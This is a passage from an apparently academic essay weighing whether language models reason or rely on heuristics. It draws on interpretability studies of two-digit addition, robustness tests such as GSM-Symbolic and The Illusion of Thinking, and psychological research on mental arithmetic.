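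Undercutting can remove all the support that right answers give to the claim that a model reasons, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before seeing any answers, you think there is a 20% chance that a model has a reasoning process for some task and a 30% chance that it has heuristics for it. Assume that the two are independent, that either is enough for right answers, and that a model with neither always fails. The chance of right answers is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. Seeing right answers raises the probability of reasoning from 20% to 0.2/0.44, or about 45%. If you then learn that the model has the heuristics, the probability falls back to 20%, because the heuristics would have produced right answers with or without reasoning.

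So undercutting returns you to your starting view, whether you were almost certain that machines can't reason or had an open mind. But this holds only if whether a model uses heuristics is independent of whether it reasons. If heuristics exclude reasoning, the probability that the model reasons drops to zero. If using such heuristics is one way of reasoning, learning about them doesn't weaken the claim that the model reasons. Most of the dispute is about which of these three relations holds.

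### Clever Hans and Block's machine

Sometimes learning how a system works does undermine what people believed about it. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof, and many observers thought he could do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his findings in 1907, tested Hans under different conditions. Hans did well when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and failed when the questioner didn't know it or stood out of sight. Pfungst worked out that questioners made a slight, unintended movement when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans used this as his cue to stop.

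Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and outputs the next line. Millière and Buckner explain that Block proposed it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which treats the ability to converse like a person as evidence of intelligence. The machine would pass, but any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

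Hans was caught failing, whereas Block's machine gives sensible replies for as long as its stored conversations last. But in both cases other people had worked out the answers, since Hans's questioner had done the sum and the machine's programmers had composed its replies. The horse and the machine only passed the answers on, so their right answers are evidence of other people's abilities.

The addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku works differently. Both of its paths start from the numbers in the prompt, and the answer depends on those numbers in a way that researchers can partly predict. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, with the tens digit still correct. The prompt contained no cue to the answer, and the model got 95 by combining a rough estimate with the sum's last digit, neither of which is enough alone.

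A sceptic can reply that the model still relies on other people's answers, because it learned that 6 plus 9 ends in 5 from text by people who had already done such sums. On this view, training compressed those answers into a smaller version of Block's table. The reply has some force, because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and the training text may well contain most of them. But compression gave the model parts that it can reuse and combine. The "6 plus 9" feature helps with 36+59, with 16+89 and with the end time of an astronomical observation, whereas an entry for one conversation in Block's machine is useless in another. Right answers to two-digit sums would not show whether a model combines such parts or has memorised every sum. The experiments inside the model do show this, so sceptics who cite them are also citing the best evidence that the model is not a version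 of Block's machine.

### What people relied on

The first premise, that we credit models with reasoning because they give the same answers as a stepwise procedure, is ambiguous. It might mean that people took the answers as a sign that the model used that procedure. Anyone who thought Claude 3.5 Haiku carried the 1 when adding was mistaken, and the attribution graph removes their reason for thinking so. Or the premise might mean only that people took correct answers as a sign of some general ability.

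Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, describe the usual grounds in a way closer to the second reading. Models answer questions, give advice, make jokes and work through complex problems, and people treat this behaviour as evidence of a mind, as they do with one another. The paper borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. After a lifetime of letters, you would believe that your pen-pal had a mind, though you had never seen her. Harnad thinks that if she turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to change your view for that reason alone. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that attributing mental states is a reasonable default that specific evidence can defeat.

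Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, rely even less on any theory of how models work. They defend the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans. They treat "it answered my question" as an observation and infer from it whatever answering a question requires, such as understanding it. If they are right, the evidence never included an assumption about the model's procedure, so discovering that procedure does not weaken it.

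Clever Hans is a problem for this view, because his audience could have said just as confidently that they saw him answer. A sceptic can also point out that the pen-pal example leaves out a fact about people. Someone who gets many unfamiliar problems right has nearly always worked them out, because people can't memorise enough to succeed in any other way. Our judgments can depend on this fact even if we never think about it. But a system that has processed more worked sums than anyone could read in a lifetime may have other ways of succeeding. Learning that it uses one of them would undercut our judgment, just as you would think again about your pen-pal if you found that she copied her letters out of a book. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves say that we have less to go on with a chatbot than with someone we meet, whom we can compare with ourselves.

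So a sceptic only needs to claim that people assumed there was no easy way to get the answers, not that they had a particular procedure in mind. That assumption was wrong for two-digit sums, because an exact last digit and an estimate to within five are enough to determine the answer.

### How far the addition findings reach

The evidence that heuristics produced the answers is good but narrow. Researchers have traced two-digit addition in one commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and have studied simple arithmetic in a few open models. An argument about reasoning in general would need similar findings for proofs, planning and diagnosis. The same tracing method also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step when it gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. If one prompt were enough to show how a model reaches its answers in general, a defender of model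 reasoning could cite this one.

Sceptics can more plausibly argue that right answers are weaker evidence of reasoning if rough rules can produce them, even if other tasks use different mechanisms. Two-digit addition looked like a clear case of following a method before anyone traced it. If people were wrong about that, they should be less confident about other tasks, even untraced ones. This is reasonable, but how much confidence they should lose depends on how closely the other task resembles two-digit addition, which has few possible questions and two rough rules that together determine the answer. The traced tasks are also a skewed sample, because the published graphs are the successful ones, and these probably over-represent short problems with simple mechanisms.

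Some defenders of model reasoning make equally bold generalisations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider the objection that language models memorise a lot of text and use shallow heuristics to extend it to new questions. They answer that models generalise too well for this to be true, citing two experiments. In one, a network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. It first memorised its training examples, scoring 100% on them but poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and did well on both, and it later lost the memorised answers. In the other, researchers trained Othello-GPT without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. It did as well on the withheld games as on the rest.

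Both experiments used small networks trained on a single task, so they can't rule out heuristics in language models generally if tracing two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku is too narrow to establish them. In Pythia-6.9B, the closest comparison from a general language model, Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign of one method replacing another. The Othello result is also ambiguous, because a large set of local rules can generalise to an unseen opening if the same patterns of discs appear there. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge the evidence that Othello-GPT uses thousands of such rules, and say that this may make its behaviour "less psychological", since a few general rules used in pursuit of a goal would look more like thought.

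### Whether heuristics compete with reasoning

Grzankowski and colleagues call arguments of this type etiological, meaning that they appeal to the causes of a model's behaviour. (They discuss separately the strategy of showing that an ability breaks down on altered problems.) They sort etiological arguments by whether the cause in question is the model's training or its mechanism, and by whether it makes a mental explanation unnecessary or impossible. These are their examples, slightly simplified:

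| | Mental explanation unnecessary | Mental explanation impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model describes conscious experiences because its training text contains such descriptions | The model learned to write by predicting words, and only learning through conversation gives understanding |
| Mechanism | Next-token prediction explains the model's apparent assertions, so there is no need to suppose that it has beliefs | The model's outputs come from matrix multiplication, and only a system with a body can feel pain |

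The five-step argument appeals to a mechanism and treats reasoning as an unnecessary explanation. The stronger conclusion treats it as an impossible one.

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, an argument that a mental explanation is unnecessary must show that a non-mental explanation competes with it, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the non-mental explanation is better. They doubt that the usual arguments show the first. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by citing her thirst or the activity of her nerves, and few people conclude from the nerve activity that she wasn't thirsty. A sceptic who says that a model is only multiplying matrices must either debunk human minds in the same way or explain why the two cases differ.

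Shevlin, a co-author of that paper, develops the point in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. We can describe an information-processing system by what it computes, by the steps it uses to compute it, and by the physical parts that carry out the steps. For example, someone who senses temperature is monitoring whether it is too hot or too cold. She does so by comparing the activity of warm and cold sensors, using nerves in her skin and regions of her brain. None of these descriptions replaces another. Shevlin uses the scheme against what he calls the architectural redundancy argument, the claim that a complete description of a system's algorithm makes a description in mental terms superfluous.

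This reply is strong against "it's only matrix multiplication", but the heuristics argument is different. Matrix multiplication is a low-level description that fits whether or not the model carries the 1. "It combines an estimate with a last digit" and "it adds the columns and carries" both describe the steps, so they compete as explanations of a given answer. The attribution graph supports the first, and a defender would be wrong to reply that both could be true at different levels. "It combines an estimate with a last digit" is compatible with "it adds", however, because adding is what the steps accomplish.

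The argument then depends on whether "it reasons" describes what a system does, like "it adds", or how the system does it, like "it carries the 1". Shevlin distinguishes shallow mental concepts, which apply to a system more or less regardless of its internal workings, from deep ones, which require particular workings. He treats belief and desire as relatively shallow, and nausea as deep. His best example of a deep concept is mental imagery. By some estimates, about 4% of people report little or no mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. On tasks that other people solve by picturing things, such as rotating an object in the mind, they are slower but more accurate. We conclude that they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery.

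In a case like this, learning the mechanism defeats an attribution even though the performance is good and nobody else supplied the answers. Shevlin calls facts about mechanism that do this "spoilers". The sceptic's best reply to the argument from levels is that reasoning is a deep concept, so models solve reasoning problems without reasoning, just as people with aphantasia solve imagery problems without images. But sceptics have to argue for that. Most of us know from our own experience what people with aphantasia say they lack, and brain scans show that they use visual networks less. Philosophers who think reasoning requires a particular kind of process, however, disagree about which kind.

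### Which explanation is better

The argument also requires the sceptic's explanation to be the better one, and the usual reason given is that it is more parsimonious because it leaves out mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that parsimony decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. Any output a model could produce is a result of matrix multiplication, so explaining an output that way predicts nothing. Suppose a model passes a Sally-Anne test, in which it must realise that a character has a false belief about where an object is. If we explain this by saying that the model can represent what others think, we can predict that it will pass other tests of the same ability.

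They add, however, that explaining the same success by "superficial pattern matching" does predict that the model will fail when the puzzle changes slightly. They count this as a prediction of a rival hypothesis about the model, not of the claim that it multiplies matrices or predicts tokens.

The heuristics explanation of addition is of this more informative kind. It accounts for the answer 98 after researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, and for GPT-J's wrong sums, most of which are too high or too low by exactly ten. We couldn't predict either result just from knowing that a model can add. So a sceptic can concede nearly everything that Grzankowski and colleagues say about matrix multiplication and still argue that heuristics are a serious scientific rival. But knowing that the model can add does let us predict other things, such as that it will correctly continue a column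 of costs that rises by a fixed amount, and will get (4+5)*3 right. Someone who wanted to predict the model's behaviour would use both descriptions, which again suggests that they don't compete.

Some sceptics also argue that a model isn't really reasoning because it learned to predict the next token from text that includes many problems like the ones it solves. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that next-token prediction covers many tasks. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is a problem in arithmetic, and predicting the end of a syllogism about Socrates is a problem in logic. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a model would predict a physics textbook more accurately if it represented some physics. These replies show that training for prediction could produce reasoning. But such training rewards anything that improves prediction, including shortcuts, and in the models that Nikankin and colleagues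 studied it produced thousands of neurons that apply narrow rules.

Shevlin thinks that arguments from training have more force against what models write about themselves. Human text is full of references to thoughts and feelings, so we would expect a model trained on it to claim to have them whether or not it did. This explanation does compete with the claim that the statements are true. It is also harder to apply to people, who acquire their concepts through years of contact with the world and one another. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 can be doubted on the same grounds, because explanations of column addition are common in text.

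### Whether the heuristics are enough

Cappelen and Dever dispute the premise that heuristics are enough to explain the answers. They begin with what they call the "Just an X" fallacy, in which someone describes a model as autocomplete and concludes that it is just autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. A more careful sceptic adds the premise that the features of autocomplete explain everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever object that nobody has come close to showing this, for language models or for the human brain.

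They also think the added premise begs the question. If the things to be explained include understanding questions and answering them, then someone who explains them has accepted that the model understands, and is no longer a sceptic. If they don't, the sceptic has assumed from the start that the model has no such abilities.

A neutral description of the evidence weakens this dilemma. Both sides agree that the model outputs 95 when given 36+59, gets nearly all such sums right, and makes errors that follow a certain pattern. A sceptic can ask whether heuristics explain those facts without first deciding whether producing 95 counts as answering a question. Researchers have also come much closer to a full explanation of two-digit addition in these models than of language models as a whole.

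These studies haven't quite shown that rules of this kind fully explain the models' answers. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B kept nearly all of the model's performance, which shows that its components are almost enough, but not that the rules Nikankin and colleagues attributed to those components are. To show that, they would have to build a calculator from the named rules alone and check that it gives the model's answers, including its wrong ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark came nearest when they replaced the inputs to the important neurons with fitted waves and preserved about three quarters of the performance. The missing quarter could consist of similar rules or something different. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the gap is harder to estimate because the graph leaves out most of the computation.

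### What else supports the claim

The premise that nothing else supports the attribution is easy to reject if the claim is that a model reasons in general, because much of the evidence doesn't involve two-digit sums. When researchers swapped Texas for California inside a model, its answer changed to Sacramento. Models have also combined a newly invented fact with one they already knew. Even for addition, Gemma-2 9B learned from a few examples to add one to every sum. A sceptic can look for a shortcut behind each of these results, but needs separate evidence for each. This approach has sometimes worked. For example, Ma and colleagues found that none of the "reasoning features" they examined closely represented reasoning.

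Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, question whether experiments inside a model can settle such matters. They think researchers must study a system's behavior in many settings before they can identify its mental states. Their main example is belief. Several groups have trained classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, and have taken the classifiers' success as a sign of belief. But the model might only accept the statement, as a lawyer accepts for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across settings, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. A classifier trained on a list of true and false sentences can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because the setting never varies.

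They draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in their own electric field. When two of the fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other. Scientists first mapped this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They later watched the fish hunt and realised that such signals mainly resemble communication, whereas prey produce narrow, local signals. When they used narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

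The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku partly fits this pattern. In the graph for 36+59 alone, the "6 plus 9" feature looks like a rule for doing sums. Lindsey and colleagues discovered its wider role only by finding it active in tables and reference lists and testing what it did there. Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by changing how the horse was questioned, without examining its internal mechanisms.

Different readings of the same mechanism can also depend on assumptions about behaviour. Friedman and Duede discuss an argument by Williams, in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, about a model writing a rhyming couplet. After the model settles on "hat" as the final word, "cat" still influences the line. Williams takes this as evidence against the model intending to write "hat", because intentions involve commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people who plan well also keep a Plan B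 in mind, and that it shapes how they carry out Plan A. By the same reasoning, a process for adding numbers or making a diagnosis isn't necessarily disorganised just because several paths are active at once.

Friedman and Duede recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. In a severe test of a hypothesis, a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. Two-digit addition isn't a severe test of reasoning, because a model with a few rough rules passes it. By this standard, right answers to such sums were weak evidence of reasoning before anyone looked inside a model, and the interpretability studies explain why. That supports the undercutting argument for addition, but not for problems that rough rules would almost certainly get wrong.

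A sceptic can answer with Block's machine, which would pass any behavioural test, however severe, that fits within its stored conversations. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out such a machine, though its impossible size can. Friedman and Duede can accept this, since they regard work on mechanisms as worthwhile but not as the main part of the explanation. This is harder for Cappelen and Dever, who, as Friedman and Duede report, hold that findings about mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. Cappelen and Dever imagine a module that constrains what a brain does without being part of its neural circuitry. Someone who recorded only neurons would never find it, though no explanation of the brain's behaviour would be complete without it. A sceptic can reply that no such module could go unrecorded in a language model, because researchers can in principle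 record and alter every number in the computation. In practice they still can't interpret most of those numbers, so they may record a process without recognising it.

### From "unsupported" to "false"

The stronger conclusion needs the extra premise that answers produced by heuristics never come from reasoning. Anyone who accepts this premise can argue directly from the finding that heuristics produced the answers, without asking what people relied on or whether other evidence exists. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on this premise. Even with it, the conclusion covers only the tasks on which heuristics alone produced the answers.

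Cappelen and Dever describe two general replies to arguments like this one, which deny a model some ability because it lacks something the ability requires. The first is that the missing thing isn't required, and the second is that the model has it. For the second reply, they sometimes reverse the sceptic's argument, inferring from the model's ability that it has what the ability requires. Suppose detectives have a signed confession from Smith to a shooting, and someone objects that the killer must own a gun and Smith probably doesn't, since most people in the area don't. The detectives should conclude that Smith has a gun. But if a careful search of his house and the local gun shops' records finds nothing, and the only evidence against him is that he owed the victim money, they should consider that he may be innocent. Which way to argue depends on which claim has better evidence.

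In the case of addition, the sceptic argues that reasoning about sums requires working through them in steps, that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't do this, and that it therefore doesn't reason about sums. A defender has little basis for reversing the argument and claiming that the model does reason about sums, so it must add the columns somewhere. The graph for 36+59 contains no carry, and the two paths explain the answer without one. By Cappelen and Dever's own standard, the defender should instead deny that reasoning about sums requires column addition. Cappelen and Dever usually support this kind of reply by pointing to people who have the ability without the supposed requirement, so its success here depends on how people do arithmetic.

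A sceptic might try to reach the stronger conclusion without the extra premise by saying that we shouldn't believe in processes for which there is no evidence. But failing to find something is good evidence that it's absent only if the search would probably have found it. The search for a carry in 36+59 was fairly good, though not exhaustive, because the graph has gaps. Nobody has made a comparable search for reasoning in general, and it is hard to say what would count as one without an agreed account of what to look for.

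None of the philosophical accounts in the previous section supplies the extra premise, because none of them excludes heuristics as such from reasoning. A sceptic would therefore do better to argue that a model's rules for a task are too closely tied to particular contents to count as reasoning. For addition, the evidence on that point is mixed.

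## Whether heuristic mechanisms make models fail on new problems

If a model's rules are tied to particular contents, it should do worse when the contents change. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internals, by making controlled changes to problems it can solve. Much of the sceptical case rests on tests like these, and most of the people who ran them didn't study circuits.

### The robustness strategy

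Grzankowski and colleagues call this way of arguing the robustness strategy. They imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests, so that the tutor thinks she understands arithmetic. Then other instructors test her, and she does no better than chance. Perhaps she cheated, or perhaps the tutor kept reusing questions and she had memorised the answers. The general argument runs:

1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed reliably on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
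2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The conclusion holds only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge or skill someone has, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A tired waiter who adds up a bill wrongly still knows how to add. Grzankowski and colleagues note that the extra demands of a task, limits on computation or interference from other mechanisms could similarly hide a language model's competence.

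Their example is the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", which many models have answered wrongly. They compare the failure to a limitation of eyesight, because a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without the separate letters. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token, and both got over 99% right. So the models did have information about the letters, which weakens the comparison. However, spelling a word puts its letters into the model's input one after another, while a model that gives a count at once has to use letters that are not in its input.

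Grzankowski and colleagues raise two further problems. First, nobody has said how new a test question has to be. A test proves little if its questions are only slight variations on ones in the training data, but people also depend on having seen similar problems before. Second, it is unclear how far a system's errors may differ from human errors before we should deny that it has the human ability.

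### Familiar tasks and likely answers

McCoy and colleagues predicted where language models would fail by considering how they are trained. They expected a model trained to predict text to favour likely text when it is unsure, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this on eleven tasks, including a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A person who knows the method can decode any shift, but only shifts of 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (a convention on internet forums) are common on the web.

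GPT-4 decoded 82% of shift-cipher messages correctly when the shift was 1 and 76% when it was 3, but only 2% when it was 2. It got at least half right with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with any of the 22 uncommon shifts, although every prompt stated the shift and included an example. Its wrong answers were often fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." With a common cipher, it also did better when the answer was likely text, getting 51% right for ordinary sentences and 13% for jumbles of words. On acronyms, it got 76% right when joining the first letters of a list of words and 3% when joining the second letters.

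These results are hard to explain as slips, because a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. The models seem to be using what Shea calls content-specific computation, with a separate skill for each familiar shift. The results are some of the best behavioural evidence that sceptics have, but they concern models from 2023.

A year later the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through a hidden chain of thought before answering. Its scores on the common and rare versions of a task were close in all five pairs tested. For example, it got 100% of first-letter acronyms right and 99.9% of second-letter ones. The gap came back when the tasks were made harder. When sorting words that all began with i, for instance, the model did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers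 its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. So the new training moved the point at which the model began to fail, but the model still did worse on rarer tasks and less likely answers.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For another set, GSM-NoOp, they added details that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. When asked how many kiwis he has, Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five.

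The researchers tested 25 models, which saw eight worked examples and wrote out their steps. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
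| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models replicate reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning. Their results on GSM8K problems with new names and numbers are poor evidence for this. They suspect that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, which would inflate the scores on the originals. But Gemma 2 9B still solved 79% of the altered problems, and leaked answers to the originals can't explain that.

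Even the small drops are uncertain. A score of 87 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, but the researchers' main significance test treated the original score as exact. Critics objected to this, and the researchers accept in an appendix that the drops would not be significant under the critics' assumptions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. The drop was significant in 8 of them, before correcting for the number of models tested. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, and 100 underlying questions are too few to detect small drops reliably.

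Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. Once they allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When they asked the models to write a short program and ran it to get the answer, the size of the numbers stopped having a significant effect. They argue that a failure of arithmetic shouldn't count as a failure of reasoning. In just two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they could find no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

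They didn't retest questions with irrelevant details, which caused much larger drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra detail, but most of the models they discuss did no better. This is good evidence of a weakness, though it's less clear what the weakness is. School problems rarely include irrelevant information, so a solver may reasonably assume that every detail matters. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins", and o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items. The intended answer ignores the donation. A person could defend leaving those items out, but not subtracting the small kiwis.

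### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, several of the same Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested models on puzzles that can be enlarged step by step without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, restacking blocks and ferrying people across a river. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and compared DeepSeek-R1, which thinks in writing, with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. They collected 25 attempts of up to 64,000 tokens at each size and used a simulator to check every move.

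On small puzzles, the models without written thinking did as well as or better than those with it. Written thinking helped on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero, and near that point the thinking models began to write less, although they were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

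*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a published reply whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the test confuses the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. It argues that the models hit limits on output length, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty.

Some arithmetic shows how much the objection about length explains. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The last column supposes, purely for illustration, that a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time:

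| Disks | Moves | Tokens available per move | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 504 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 63 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 16 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2 | practically none |

A model can't write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks within the length limit, so failure at that size doesn't show whether it knows the method. The solution for 10 disks fits, so the limit doesn't explain failure there unless the model spends most of its tokens on thinking. But accuracy would also collapse suddenly if a model used a sound method and made rare slips, so a sudden collapse doesn't show that the models lacked a method. Asking for a program that generates the moves would separate knowing the method from carrying it out.

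The objection about unsolvable puzzles is easy to verify. In the river puzzle, each actor has an agent, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own is there. For more than three pairs, the boat holds three people. While there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with his own agent, so each bank holds complete pairs. At best, three agents cross to join their three actors, and then one pair has to bring the boat back. Sending another pair across only to have a pair return makes no progress, so the remaining agents have to cross together. With five pairs, the three remaining agents fit in the boat, but with six pairs there are four, which is too many. Any puzzle with six or more pairs therefore has no solution, and a score of zero on it reflects a flaw in the test.

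### Newer models, written steps and tools

Tests from 2026 suggest that irrelevant information still lowers models' accuracy, though less for the strongest models. *QMFOL* (2026) adds as many as 20 distractor rules to logic problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost less accuracy than the other models. Qwen3-32B, the least robust model, lost accuracy mostly because of the distractors themselves, and the extra length of the text had little effect.

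*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether seven public models could tell if a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Because a model can score well by usually answering yes, the models also had to give an assignment of true and false that satisfies the conditions. One model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, often ran past its output limit even on moderately sized problems, so output limits, which complicated the Apple study, are still a problem. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026 on the irrelevant-detail problems from 2024. Długosz and colleagues used only open models with under 30 billion parameters.

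Meanwhile, models have become much better at mathematics. Millière and Buckner report in their 2026 survey that leading models are increasingly good at competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. They also report that models trained to write a chain of thought consistently beat other models on reasoning tasks, and can solve some problems that a single forward pass can't, because each step needs the result of the one before. These gains show what models can do when they can write out intermediate steps, not whether their single-pass answers come from anything better than heuristics. The same is true of the jump from 3% to 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, since o1-preview could write the letters down first, and of any gain that comes from running code.

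The models in the GSM-Symbolic tests and the thinking models in the Apple study wrote out their steps, so their errors aren't direct evidence about single-pass heuristics. But when a model writes "88 − 5 = 83" in the middle of a solution, it still has to produce the 83 without further steps, quite possibly by the kind of paths that Lindsey and colleagues found. That might be why some of the models that Długosz and colleagues tested did worse with larger numbers.

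Recent evidence is mixed on how well models do when they answer without writing out steps. Gemini 3 Pro got most of Redwood Research's two-step questions right, but most of the models Bie and colleagues tested became less accurate as sums got longer.

### Whether the circuits predict the errors

Linking brittleness to heuristics requires evidence that the rules found inside a model cause its failures on altered problems. Heuristics and brittleness can each occur without the other. Othello-GPT seems to rely on local rules, yet it almost never picks an illegal move. A model can also have a general mechanism and still fail, as when its knowledge of the world overrides its circuit for syllogisms. In that case the model has the competence but fails in performance.

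For arithmetic with small numbers, researchers have partly linked heuristics to errors. Nikankin and colleagues could predict which sums a model would get wrong after they switched off particular neurons, but for the intact model they only compared sums it had already gotten right and wrong. GPT-J combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, which explains why its answers are so often off by ten, but not which sums it will get wrong this way. Biran and colleagues traced failures on two-step questions to a lookup that happens too late, but it would be odd to call that a heuristic.

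The studies of word problems, ciphers and puzzles looked only at models' answers and written steps, so they don't show that heuristic mechanisms caused the failures. Długosz and colleagues say that their explanations are hypotheses, and that confirming them would take methods such as activation patching or circuit tracing.

In a proper test, researchers would identify a model's rules on one set of problems and, before running it on a second set, use those rules to predict which problems it will get wrong. Their predictions would have to be more accurate than an obvious guess, such as that problems with larger numbers are harder. Two-digit addition in GPT-J would be a good place to start, because the model gets about a fifth of those sums wrong. If the two-path account is right, researchers should be able to read the model's rough estimate of each sum from its activations and predict an error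 of ten wherever that estimate is off by more than about five.

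## How people do mental arithmetic and expert judgment

Psychologists can rarely intervene in a person's brain while she adds, so they infer her method from how long she takes, which sums she gets wrong and what she says she did. The most reliable finding is that people take longer to add larger numbers. Adults answer 9+6 more slowly than 3+4 and make more mistakes on it. Psychologists call this the problem-size effect, and much of their research on addition tries to explain it.

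### Solution times and stored sums

Groen and Parkman timed first graders doing addition in 1972. Each extra unit in the smaller number added about 410 milliseconds, which fits counting up from the larger number ("4, 5, 6" for 2+4). For adults, each unit added only 20 milliseconds. According to Barrouillet and Thevenot's *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (2013), Groen and Parkman thought this was too fast for counting and proposed that adults recall the answer from memory, counting only when recall fails, about once in twenty sums. Counting at about 400 milliseconds per unit in one sum out of twenty would add 20 milliseconds per unit to the average, even though no individual answer would show that increase.

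Ashcraft and Battaglia (1978) objected that counting should make solution times rise in a straight line. The times they measured rose more and more steeply, and the square of the sum predicted them best. They proposed that people search a mental table of the basic sums, starting from the corner at 0+0 and taking longer to reach entries further out. The evidence for a curve was weak. Twelve people judged each of the 100 one-digit sums once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. Across all 200 problems, the times correlated 0.512 with the sum and 0.498 with its square. The sum and its square correlate so closely (0.966) that it is hard to tell from data like these which one matters.

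Most later researchers dropped the table but still held that adults retrieve stored answers. They think recall is slower for larger sums because children practise them less and get them wrong more often, which leaves a weaker memory of the right answer and stronger memories of wrong ones.

### Several methods in the same person

Siegler and Shrager built a model on this idea in 1984. In the model, each sum is linked to several possible answers with different strengths. In an example from Siegler's *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, the answer 3 has 80% of the total strength for 2+1, so a child who tries to remember the answer retrieves 3 in 80% of attempts. She says it only if its strength exceeds a threshold called the confidence criterion. Otherwise she tries again or switches to a slower method such as counting. For 3+5 the strength is spread over several answers, so she is more likely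 to end up counting. Every answer she gives strengthens its link with the sum, so a child who counts accurately soon stops needing to count.

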